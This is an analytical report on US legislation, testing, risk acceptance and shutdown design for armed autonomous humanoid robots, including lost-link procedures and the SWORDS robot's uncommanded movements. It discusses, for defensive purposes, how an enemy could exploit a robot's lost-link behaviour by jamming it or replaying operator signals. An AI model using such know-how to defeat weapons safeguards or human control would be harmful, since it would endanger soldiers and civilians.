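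The bill is narrower than the headline of Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) suggests. The bill text quoted in the article would ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same standard, so an autonomous weapon that passed senior review could presumably meet it. The bill's unconditional ban covers decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

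The committee added a second standard, "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include methods for intervening or ending the use of force;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target selection data and logic;
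- comply with the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement, treaties and department policy.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate on 4 June, gives a better idea of what such terms might mean. The committee used substantial portions of it, though the two texts differ. Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's situation, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law.

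The bill's design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those for supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". Without such qualifications, the law might prohibit ordinary homing missiles that nobody can recall after launch. But the maker of a humanoid designed for tunnels could argue that supervision isn't practicable where radio signals don't reach. The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee text doesn't mention these qualifications, and whether they survive will greatly affect how strictly the law requires human control.

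Manual control is awkward for a humanoid. Kelly's version would require manual control when the autonomous system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack", but jamming may also cut the link the operator needs to take over. A cable or a soldier beside the robot could get around this, as could a design that stops the robot from firing before dealing with how it walks.

### Records and near misses

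The bill's record-keeping requirement may be its most useful part for humanoid robots. After a shooting in a house, investigators would want to know what the cameras recorded, how the software classified the person who was shot and who, if anyone, selected that person as a target. The 2023 directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't specifically require a record of each target selection.

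Kelly's bill would also require records of what the operator did, in enough detail to review an engagement afterwards. For software like Velocity's, which turns overheard radio traffic into tasks, a useful record would need to include the message the robot acted on. Without that message, the record might show that the robot went into the back room but not that it had misheard a conversation between two corporals.

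The committee's bill would set up an incident repository, a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version explicitly requires people to report a weapon that selected a target against its commander's intent, even if it never fired. For example, it would count as an incident if a humanoid marked a child with a toy gun as a target, even if its operator rejected the target. Kelly wanted the reporting to follow aviation's example, and his version would protect operators from reprisals for reporting concerns about a weapon.

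Such a collection would help with humanoids more than with most weapons because so few humanoids exist. A unit whose robot once mistook a broom for a rifle might dismiss the error, but if three units reported the same mistake, engineers would have a pattern to investigate. Under Kelly's bill, however, Congress would receive the findings in classified briefings, so outsiders would learn little about how an armed Phantom had performed.

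The design rules and repository in his wording also extend beyond weapons to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department uses, which could include the software of an unarmed supply humanoid. The directive excludes such a robot completely. If the final law used the same phrase, the department could use the repository to record an incident such as a humanoid dropping a crate of grenades, whether or not the robot counted as armed.

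Kelly's bill is narrower than the directive in another respect. It would require the Pentagon's chief operational tester to certify autonomous weapons that can choose and engage targets "without human supervision". A humanoid that chose human targets while an operator watched might not need this certification, though the directive requires senior review of it. Senator Adam Schiff's rival *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too, so it would presumably cover a humanoid that fires only at targets its operator picks.

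### The bill in December 2026

None of this was law by early December. The committee approved its bill, *Senate Bill 4784*, by 18 votes to 9 and reported it on 15 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), an attempt to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes and received 50, with 46 against. The House of Representatives passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. By mid-November the Senate had not taken up its bill, and staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise.

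Those talks were still going on at the end of the month, according to a local newspaper column, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). No final text had appeared by early December. Greenberg Traurig's list of unsettled differences includes a Senate plan for a robotics command but not the rules on human judgment. The list isn't complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that negotiators have agreed on those rules. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include robust rules in the final bill.

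Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expects Congress to settle the policy bill and the defence spending bill together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December, and in early December the two chambers had not agreed on total spending, as Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports. The dispute over battleships and total spending could therefore delay the rules for robots.

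If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The provisions he wrote with Coons would then have a good chance of returning, but probably not until the 2028 defence bill, and the president's budget request for that bill isn't due until February. Meanwhile, the department could still revise the directive and its senior reviews without a vote in Congress.

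## Testing and inspection before a robot is fielded

The officials who approve or refuse an autonomous weapon rely heavily on tests that other people run. As far as the public record shows, the Department of Defense has no separate test path for humanoids, so its ordinary rules for weapons and equipment would apply. The testing steps overlap in practice, and engineers can end up returning to an earlier step after a failure.

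| Step | Main question | Who can stop the robot there |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How could it hurt people, and how likely is that? | The official who would have to accept the risk |
| Developmental tests | Does it meet its specification? | The programme manager and the service's acquisition officials |
| Safety release | May soldiers work beside it in this trial? | For Army equipment, the Army Test and Evaluation Command |
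| Operational tests | Can ordinary soldiers use it against an opponent? | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by rejecting the test plan, if the office oversees the programme; otherwise the service |
| Retesting | Has an update broken anything? | The Director, by calling for more tests; the service, by withdrawing the robot |

### A fall onto a soldier

Military Standard 882E sets out the department's method for finding hazards and deciding who may accept the risk that remains. Directive 3000.09 requires it for weapons with autonomous functions, and programme managers also use it for unarmed equipment. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, the current edition dates from 2012 and was amended in September 2023. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory.

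Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible accident and its probability over the life of the equipment.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

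A catastrophic accident could kill someone or disable them totally and permanently. A critical accident could cause a permanent partial disability, a marginal one would make someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one would cause less harm than that.

The programme manager may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official. The relevant official must accept the risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. According to AcqNotes, the user representative, who speaks for the troops receiving the equipment, must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace programme executive officers, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s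 push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). These new executives will presumably take over decisions on serious risks.

Suppose an 80-kilogram humanoid climbs a staircase ahead of a squad, misses a step and falls backwards onto the soldier below. The fall could break the soldier's neck, so the severity is catastrophic. If the engineers expect such an accident at some point in a robot's life, they rate the probability as occasional, which makes the risk high. The Army's acquisition chief would have to personally accept that risk or tell the engineers to reduce it.

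The standard ranks the remedies available to engineers. The best is to remove the hazard, perhaps by keeping the robot off stairs. Failing that, they can change the design, for example by making the robot lighter. Next come protective devices, such as a reflex that drops the robot to its knees when it starts to tip, and then warnings, such as an alarm. Training and procedures come last. A rule against standing below the robot is inexpensive, but a soldier under fire may forget it.

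If the kneeling reflex made the accident unlikely but still possible, the engineers could classify the accident as remote. The risk would then drop to serious, and the programme executive officer could accept it. If they classified the accident as improbable, the risk would drop to medium, and the programme manager could accept it alone. The manager is also responsible for delivering the robot on time, and so has a motive to prefer "improbable". The risk of an accident that could kill somebody never falls below medium unless the engineers eliminate the hazard.

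If the robot stumbled the same way while holding a loaded rifle or a breaching charge, that would be a separate hazard with its own rating. A rating can also change after the robot is fielded. According to AcqNotes, if accident reports or user complaints show that a risk is higher than previously thought, an official must accept the revised risk.

The matrix works less well for software, because engineers can rarely use past records to calculate the chance that a particular function will fail. The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has over a dangerous action and how bad the result could be. Software that could kill somebody when no one is able to intervene gets the strictest grade. Engineers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software itself. If they don't finish this work, the standard treats the software's contribution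 to the risk as high.

### From the test range to an opponent

Developmental tests check whether the robot can carry its load, survive rain and detect a person at the promised distance. For weapons with autonomous functions, the Department of Defense directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing and evaluating these tests. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", attack the software electronically and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the robot with new data. The directive gives the under secretary no separate veto at this step, but if the weapon needs senior review, the under secretary must approve it before formal development begins.

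The Test and Evaluation Command must issue a safety release before soldiers can handle a robot or work beside it in an Army trial. Each release covers a particular event under stated conditions, so one for daylight trials on level gravel wouldn't let a squad follow the robot up a dark staircase. The command can withhold the release to keep soldiers away from an unsafe robot, though the company could continue developing it. For now, this may be the most useful check on humanoids because it also applies to unarmed equipment, so nobody has to decide first whether a robot that can pick up a rifle counts as a weapon.

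In operational tests, ordinary soldiers take over from the company's engineers. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their tactics as they learn. DARPA's organisers degraded the radio link in Pomona according to their own plan, but an adaptive opponent might notice that the robot pauses at the top of each staircase and jam its radio link there. The opponent might leave a dummy with a broomstick in a doorway, or pretend to surrender. A fair test of an armed humanoid would also need role-players acting as residents, because a robot that aims at them has failed even if it beats the enemy squad.

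By law, a major programme can't enter full-rate production until its initial operational tests are complete. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans for those tests but can't simply order the Army to keep a bad robot out of service. After the tests, the director's main power is to report the findings to the defence secretary and Congress.

The follow-on contracts from the Army's competition are tiny compared with a major weapons programme, so the Director would probably oversee testing of the resulting humanoid prototype only if the office chose to add it to its oversight list. The directive still requires rigorous tests of a weapon with autonomous functions, however it is bought, but without the Director's oversight the Army would largely be checking its own purchase.

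Testing continues after the robot has passed its initial tests. When engineers change the software, the directive requires them to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features, using automated tools and simulation where feasible. They must also identify any new "operating states", which for a humanoid might include standing, climbing, carrying and aiming. An update that lets the robot go straight from climbing to aiming changes the "state transition matrix", the directive's term for the list of moves allowed between states. Such a change may require new operational tests of the whole robot.

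### Learned behaviour

Software is easiest to retest when engineers can find the rule they changed. In a conventional program, an engineer might write a rule that the gun must not fire when a sensor detects a raised safety lever. A tester can read that rule, raise the lever and check the result. A robot trained on examples may have no such rule for recognizing that a man is surrendering. Its response depends on millions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and a tester can learn very little about what the robot will do by reading them.

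A robot that passes tests on particular cases may still fail in cases that weren't tested. It might recognise surrender when a man raises both hands in good light, and also when he kneels, but miss it when he kneels in smoke with one arm in a sling. With a simpler machine, engineers can often test the extremes and assume that it will work correctly in between. That assumption is much less safe with a trained network, which may give different answers for two pictures that look nearly identical to a person.

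If engineers retrain a robot with examples of men with slings, they may also change how it recognizes men carrying tools, so they have to repeat many tests that the old version passed. Retesting would be even harder for the Phantom, because its two learned models could each pass their own tests and still fail when used together.

Simulation makes it easier to test a large number of cases. Training runs like Aptima's could expose a weak ankle movement long before anyone gets hurt. But the results depend on how accurate the simulation is, and loose rubble is easier to simulate accurately than the behavior of a frightened teenager.

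### Three hundred clean trials

If testers send an armed humanoid into 300 rooms with role-players in them and it never selects the wrong person as a target, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent per room, at 95 percent confidence and treating the rooms as independent trials.

Let *p* be the chance of an error in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

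(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, is about 3/*n*. For 300 trials without an error, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%.

A robot that picked the wrong person in one room out of every hundred would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, so a perfect score can't confidently rule out error rates below 1%. The true rate could be far lower. If the robot made a single error, the testers would need about 475 trials to reach the same bound.

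| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at ten minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 3,000,000 | About one in a million | 57 years |

An error rate of 1% per encounter would be far too high for a robot on patrol. If it met 200 residents in a week, it would wrongly select two of them as targets on average.

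The same arithmetic makes it hard to show by testing that an accident is rare enough for the low-probability categories in the 882E matrix. The standard's appendix suggests that a "remote" accident should have a probability below one in 1,000 over the life of the equipment. If a robot climbs 500 staircases in its life with a soldier below it, the chance of crushing him on any one climb has to be below about one in 500,000. Testers would need roughly 1.5 million climbs without such an accident to show that directly. In practice they would count ordinary falls, which are common enough to measure, and separately estimate how often a fall would hit and kill somebody. That is sensible, but each estimate adds an assumption that somebody should check.

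Even the 1% figure is less reliable on the battlefield, because the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's later work. Three hundred visits to the same mock-up flat are closer to one trial repeated many times than to 300 independent trials. A real house may have mirrors, a burst pipe or a dog, and the robot may arrive with mud on its cameras. The enemy will also look for conditions in which the robot fails, so the most important failures may occur in conditions the testers rarely sampled.

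Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count of trials to zero. Earlier trials may still be useful if engineers can show that the change couldn't have affected the behaviour they tested. This is fairly easy to show for a new battery gauge, but very hard for a retrained vision system. A unit updated monthly would need to repeat its 50 hours of room trials every month just to keep the 1% bound.

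### Civilian standards for robots that balance

Civilian safety standards don't yet fully address robots that have to balance, so evidence from industry, where humanoids also work near people, may be of limited use to a military buyer. Rules for factory robots were developed for machines bolted to the floor. Cutting the power is usually the safest response for those machines, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone.

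The International Organization for Standardization has been working on ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. The standard would set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they stay upright only while their control systems keep working. These include legged robots and some wheeled ones. The standard was still a draft in 2025, and such projects often take two or three years, so manufacturers may wait some time for a final text to certify their robots against.

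A finished standard should give engineers common ways to describe and reduce the danger of a robot falling onto a soldier. But it is for industrial use, and a factory can level its floors, train its workers and mark out an area that nobody enters while the robot is moving, none of which an infantry squad can do in somebody else's house. An industrial standard also doesn't need to cover whether the robot can tell a civilian from a soldier, or how it behaves when somebody deliberately tries to make it fall. ISO 13482, an older standard for personal care robots, expressly excludes military robots.

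If the department buys commercial humanoids, a supplier may offer a civilian safety certificate as proof that the robot is ready for soldiers. The certificate would be reasonable evidence about pinched fingers and overheating batteries, but the Army would still need its own safety release covering the robot's use on stairs.

### What a weapons reviewer would need to know

Lawyers must also review the robot. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. China and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover all applicable domestic and international law, in particular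 the law of war.

An ordinary rifle such as the M4 passes legal review easily. The lawyer asks whether it causes needless suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a lawful target and whether any treaty bans it. For a humanoid holding an M4, the answers depend on who or what aims it. If an operator aims through a camera, the lawyer would want to know how much the operator can see and how long the picture takes to arrive. If software selects the targets, the lawyer would also need its error rates with civilians, wounded fighters and people surrendering, measured in the kind of place where the robot will work.

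A general-purpose robot makes the list much longer. At a minimum, a reviewer would need to know:

- which weapons and ammunition the robot may use, and what stops it from picking up others;
- which tasks and surroundings the service has in mind, and who may be nearby;
- which decisions the operator makes and which the software makes;
- which software version the testers examined, and how often it made mistakes.

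The department has published no checklist for humanoids, so these questions are inferred from the law's purpose and the way the robots work. A sensible approval would name the permitted weapons and uses and require another review before anyone added to them. Without such limits, the lawyer would have to review the robot with every object it might hold, which would be unworkable.

The directive requires a legal review of modifications but doesn't define how large a change has to be, which makes the requirement hard to apply to software. A weekly patch that improves the robot's footing hardly needs review, but one that changes how it recognises rifles probably does. The lawyer may have to rely on an engineer to explain which kind of patch it is. Legal review can't make up for weak testing, because without test figures a lawyer can't judge whether the robot can recognise people who are surrendering.

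### Who is left to inspect

All of this requires people with time and expertise, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found too few of them. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Department of Defense applies its principles for "responsible AI". The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO examined ten, including automatic target recognition, which an armed humanoid would need in order to find targets for itself or its operator.

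GAO surveyed one official about each of the ten projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the responsible AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

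Six teams found risks, which is partly good news because looking for risks is their job. It is more worrying that three officials didn't know about monitoring, because monitoring is how the department would learn that a robot needed new tests as its software and surroundings changed. Ten officials describing their own projects can't represent all 378. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the guidelines came from a memo and weren't binding like a department instruction. Directive 3000.09, however, requires monitoring for weapons with autonomous functions.

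The Responsible AI Division, which promotes those guidelines, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A working council that was supposed to help the services solve shared problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that during the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that joint discussion could have eased.

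The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who heads the division's parent organisation, reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025. GAO notes that the officer now comes under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also sets research priorities for autonomy in weapons, evaluates their developmental tests and signs the first senior review. One official could plausibly coordinate this work better than several, but the arrangement leaves fewer people outside the development side who can object to a robot that its sponsors want.

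Operational testing was supposed to provide that outside view, and Hegseth has cut it much more deeply. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had 94 people at the time, so this cut it by about half. The civilian cut is about three-quarters if measured, as in a later GAO report, against the 126 civilian posts the office was authorised to fill.

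The office's budget has also shrunk, though the published figures are hard to reconcile. Lebanon24, citing the magazine Responsible Statecraft, reports a proposal to cut the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the earlier reorganisation had already cut the budget by nearly 80%. If the proposed cut is in addition to that one, the office would have roughly 7% of its original budget left. The two figures may also describe overlapping cuts measured from different years. Congress could still reject the proposal.

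The effects already show in the office's oversight list, which Military Times reports fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 the following year. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. But the list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on a fast-track purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps, and a humanoid prototype might well take that route. Staff told GAO that they were covering programmes outside their expertise and singled out gaps in electronic warfare. Without enough people who understand jamming, the office would struggle to judge whether a humanoid's radio link had been tested against a realistic attack. GAO warned that faulty weapons could reach troops but didn't identify any that had.

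In August 2026 the department also took the office's reports off its public website, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is fair when it comes to details. For example, if a report revealed that a humanoid overlooks anyone lying under a blanket, enemy soldiers could use blankets to hide from it. But the department could withhold the test method and still publish whether the robot passed, how many trials it faced and whether the testers considered them realistic.

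### The case for speed

In October, GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but a GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had earlier told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring.

Hegseth defends the cuts as a way to get better weapons to troops sooner. In his 2025 memo, he wrote that the test office performed redundant functions that the law didn't require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said that November. In January 2026, he argued that moving too slowly on military AI endangered the country more than "imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't fully do what people intend).

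Soldiers can die while an unarmed supply robot waits for another round of trials, some of them while carrying supplies it could have carried. Even if the robot sometimes falls over, using it may be safer for a unit than sending a soldier across the same street. The case for fielding a robot sooner is far weaker if it selects people as targets, because much of the added risk falls on residents who had no say in accepting it. The 882E process includes a user representative for the troops but nobody who formally represents those residents.

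Careful testing can also be quick. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Defense Department's policies with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes, and keep asking users what they think. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. For a humanoid, this could mean having a squad play the enemy and attack the first prototype, while changing its hands or software is still cheap.

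## Shutdown, lost connection and the role of armed personnel

Even a well-tested humanoid will sometimes have to stop mid-task because its operator has noticed a mistake, a joint has failed or the radio signal has been lost. Unlike a truck, which stays on its wheels when the engine is off, a two-legged robot needs power to stand. Switching it off while it is upright can make it fall, possibly with a loaded rifle in its hands.

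Prather and Keller (2025) point out in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for the engineering association IEEE, that braking a humanoid's joints before shutdown doesn't remove the risk of a fall. With its joints locked, the robot can't adjust its balance on its two small feet, so engineers have to assume that it could topple.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The definitions below come from *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot arm maker Universal Robots. The last column is an inference.

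| Category | What the machine does | A walking humanoid with a loaded rifle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Falls where it is, with nothing controlling where the rifle points |
| 1 | Stops in a controlled way, then loses power | Finishes its step, kneels or lies down, then switches off |
| 2 | Stops in a controlled way and keeps its power | Stands still and keeps balancing, with live motors in its arms and trigger finger |

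Universal Robots uses a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, when an arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault. According to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, a walking humanoid's fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. The fall could also fire its rifle if the robot's finger is already curled around the trigger. But if the balance software has failed and the robot is swinging the rifle towards the squad, letting it drop may be the least bad option.

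Category 1, which the company uses for its arms' emergency stop, suits a humanoid better. But it requires working legs, working software and enough clear floor to kneel on, and any of these may be missing in an emergency. Getting down can also be dangerous. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, while a moving humanoid may have to recoil or shift other parts of its body to avoid falling. If it throws out the arm that holds the rifle, the muzzle could sweep across the soldiers beside it.

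Category 2 is convenient for a short pause because the robot can resume immediately. That also makes it a poor state in which to approach an armed robot, since a soldier can't tell from the robot's posture whether it is about to move again. The robot will still fall if its battery runs out.

Different stop categories can apply to different parts of the robot. A Category 0 stop could disable the weapon at once, while a Category 1 stop leaves the legs enough power to kneel. A remote lock on the rifle would be a more reliable way to disable it, provided the lock didn't depend on the software that had failed.

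Nobody can yet certify the kneeling to an accepted standard. The safety functions on Universal Robots' arms have certificates based on how often, per hour, a function may fail dangerously. Prather and Keller argue that this measure suits balance badly, because whether a robot keeps its balance depends on what it was doing and what was under its feet. In September 2025 they knew of no standard test for balance recovery as a safety function. A manufacturer can fit an emergency stop button to a humanoid, but has no agreed way to show how often pressing it would bring the robot safely to the ground.

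### How far it walks and how hard it falls

Suppose an 80-kilogram humanoid walks at 6 kilometres an hour, close to the Phantom's stated weight and speed. That speed is about 1.67 metres per second. If its software waits for two seconds without a signal before it does anything, the robot covers:

1.67 m/s × 2 s ≈ 3.3 m

If it then slows evenly over one second, it travels another 0.8 metres, so it could not stop within a four-metre room.

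A shorter timeout reduces the distance the robot walks before reacting but causes more false alarms. At half a second it would walk only 0.8 metres, but it might halt every time it passed a thick wall. At five seconds it would keep working through most brief interruptions, but if the connection stayed down it would walk more than eight metres with nobody able to stop it by radio. Only trials in real buildings could show which timeout is the best compromise.

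For the fall, assume that the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor. The energy released is its mass times gravity times that height:

80 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 700 J

A 20-kilogram sack of cement dropped from 3.6 metres would release about the same energy. The 700-joule figure is slightly too high for level ground, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on its back is still above the floor. On a staircase the robot may fall further, and its forward motion adds about 110 joules. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey weighed 66 kilograms and would release about 580 joules falling from the same height. They warn that such a machine could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

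The injury depends on the energy of the fall, what the robot hits and which part of the robot hits it. A robot that bends its knees first lowers itself much of the way before it tips over, so a controlled stop is useful even if the robot completes only half of it.

By a simple pendulum calculation, a rigid body with those dimensions that starts one degree off upright would reach the floor in roughly one and a half to two seconds. If the robot froze its joints at the first missed signal, it might therefore be on the ground before the two-second timeout ran out. Its software has to keep it balanced throughout, and an operator watching delayed video could not react fast enough.

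### Lost link, step by step

Lost link means that the robot no longer receives its operator's signal. A radio command to stop cannot reach it, so the robot must be able to stop on its own when it loses the signal. No armed force appears to have published a lost-link procedure for a humanoid, so the following sequence is an inference from how such robots and their radios work.

1. The control station sends a short signal several times a second, and the robot detects that one is missing. A single gap may mean only that somebody walked in front of the antenna.
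2. If the gap lasts longer than the timeout, the software treats the link as lost.
3. The weapon becomes safe. A lock blocks the trigger, and the software drops any order to fire.
4. The robot stops walking and holds its position, still balancing.
5. If the link stays down, the robot either kneels and switches off its legs or walks back along the route it came by.
6. When a signal returns, the robot checks that it comes from an authorised operator, reports its condition and waits. A person has to unlock the weapon separately.

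The weapon's timeout could be much shorter than the legs'. At 700 rounds a minute, a rifle fires about 23 rounds in two seconds but only about three in a quarter of a second. A false alarm would also do less harm, since the robot would only be unable to fire for a moment, whereas a robot that halts whenever the radio signal drops briefly may end up stuck in the open. The exception is a robot providing covering fire for soldiers crossing a street. Their commander would need to know that the covering fire could stop without warning.

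Choosing between kneeling and returning is harder. A kneeling robot can't fall far, but it may block the only staircase and leave its rifle within an enemy's reach. A returning robot doesn't block the route, but it walks armed towards soldiers who can't tell whether anyone controls it, and one of them might reasonably shoot at it. Kneeling seems the better default indoors, though returning may be better in an open street with a clear route back.

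A commander could decide before the mission what the robot should do if it loses its connection. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher S. Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients leave for a time when they can no longer make medical decisions. She is mainly concerned with operations too fast or too slow for people to follow, but a lost link also leaves the commander unable to intervene. The commander might instruct a humanoid to kneel if it is indoors, go back if it is in the street, and not fire in either case.

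Devitt also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants people to be able to intervene and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. An advance instruction records what the commander wanted, but it only partly meets this demand because nobody can correct it if the situation changes, for example if a family comes down the stairs.

An enemy who learned the sequence could exploit it. If jamming always makes the robot kneel, a jammer near the top of a staircase could make it block the squad behind. The enemy might also record the operator's signal and replay it later, so the codes that prove an operator's identity must change each time. Before the robot resumes, even a genuine operator should check the current picture and select any target again, because a neighbour may now be standing where the target was.

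### A rule that disappeared in 2023

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons carried on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. A weapon that fell outside this rule could still be permitted, but only with the approval of three senior officials.

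That sentence isn't in the Department of Defense's 2023 text, and the department has apparently not explained why publicly. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that favours a treaty on autonomous weapons, published a critical comparison of the two versions that doesn't mention the omission (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, annotated the new one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), and his note on the corresponding paragraph doesn't mention it either.

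The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant. A humanoid designed to start choosing its own targets when it lost its signal would have an autonomous mode, so it would ordinarily need senior review under the 2023 text too.

The two versions differ more in how they treat failures. The old text required engineers to plan specifically for a lost link, while the new one lists "communications degradation" among many possible causes of failure. The new text requires a weapon to stop or get further input if it can't finish an engagement within its limits of time and place, but this requirement doesn't apply to a robot that loses its link while still within those limits.

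Restoring the old sentence would have few drawbacks, and it matters more for a humanoid than for most weapons because concrete walls will often interrupt the robot's signal. But both versions would allow the robot to keep shooting at a target its operator selected before the link failed, even though nobody could then call it off. Locking the weapon, as in the third step above, is stricter than either version.

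### SWORDS and the hill

The US Army has had trouble before with an armed ground robot that moved without a command. SWORDS, a small tracked robot used in Iraq, carried an M249 light machine gun that a soldier controlled from a terminal. In 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground programmes, described cases in which "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", as Gizmodo reported. He confirmed that the robot had fired no inappropriate shots, and nobody was hurt.

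The magazine Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled SWORDS out because it made people nervous. Fahey then told Wired's defence blog, Danger Room, that the robots were still deployed (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008). Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the reports of a gun moving by itself "an urban legend". She acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006.

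A loose wire caused one of them, and the company then added redundant wiring to every circuit. A broken solder joint caused another, and the company then double-soldered its connections. The third happened in a test in which the robot sat on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours. Its motor began to overheat, and the robot shut the motor off. Gizmodo describes the motor as burnt out and reports that the robot slid backwards down the hill.

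If Black's version is right, SWORDS cut the power to protect its motor and lost its hold on the slope. A Category 0 stop has the same problem. SWORDS had tracks and couldn't fall over, but a humanoid's knee motors could easily overheat on a long staircase, and if they shut off to avoid damage, the robot would fall on anyone behind it. Designers would have to keep the motors running until the robot got down, even if one burned out.

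Black worked for the company that sold SWORDS, and the three incidents she described don't clearly explain the moving gun that Fahey described. Without the test records, it is hard to say whether they were talking about the same events. But the evidence does not support the popular version, in which the robot turned its gun on its own side.

Senior Army leaders were still uncomfortable with sending the robots on combat missions and kept them in fixed positions, according to the trade magazine National Defense. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, questioned the point of using a robot that way when a tripod would do. He said the Army had not worked out tactics and procedures for armed ground robots, and couldn't until it had enough of them to train with.

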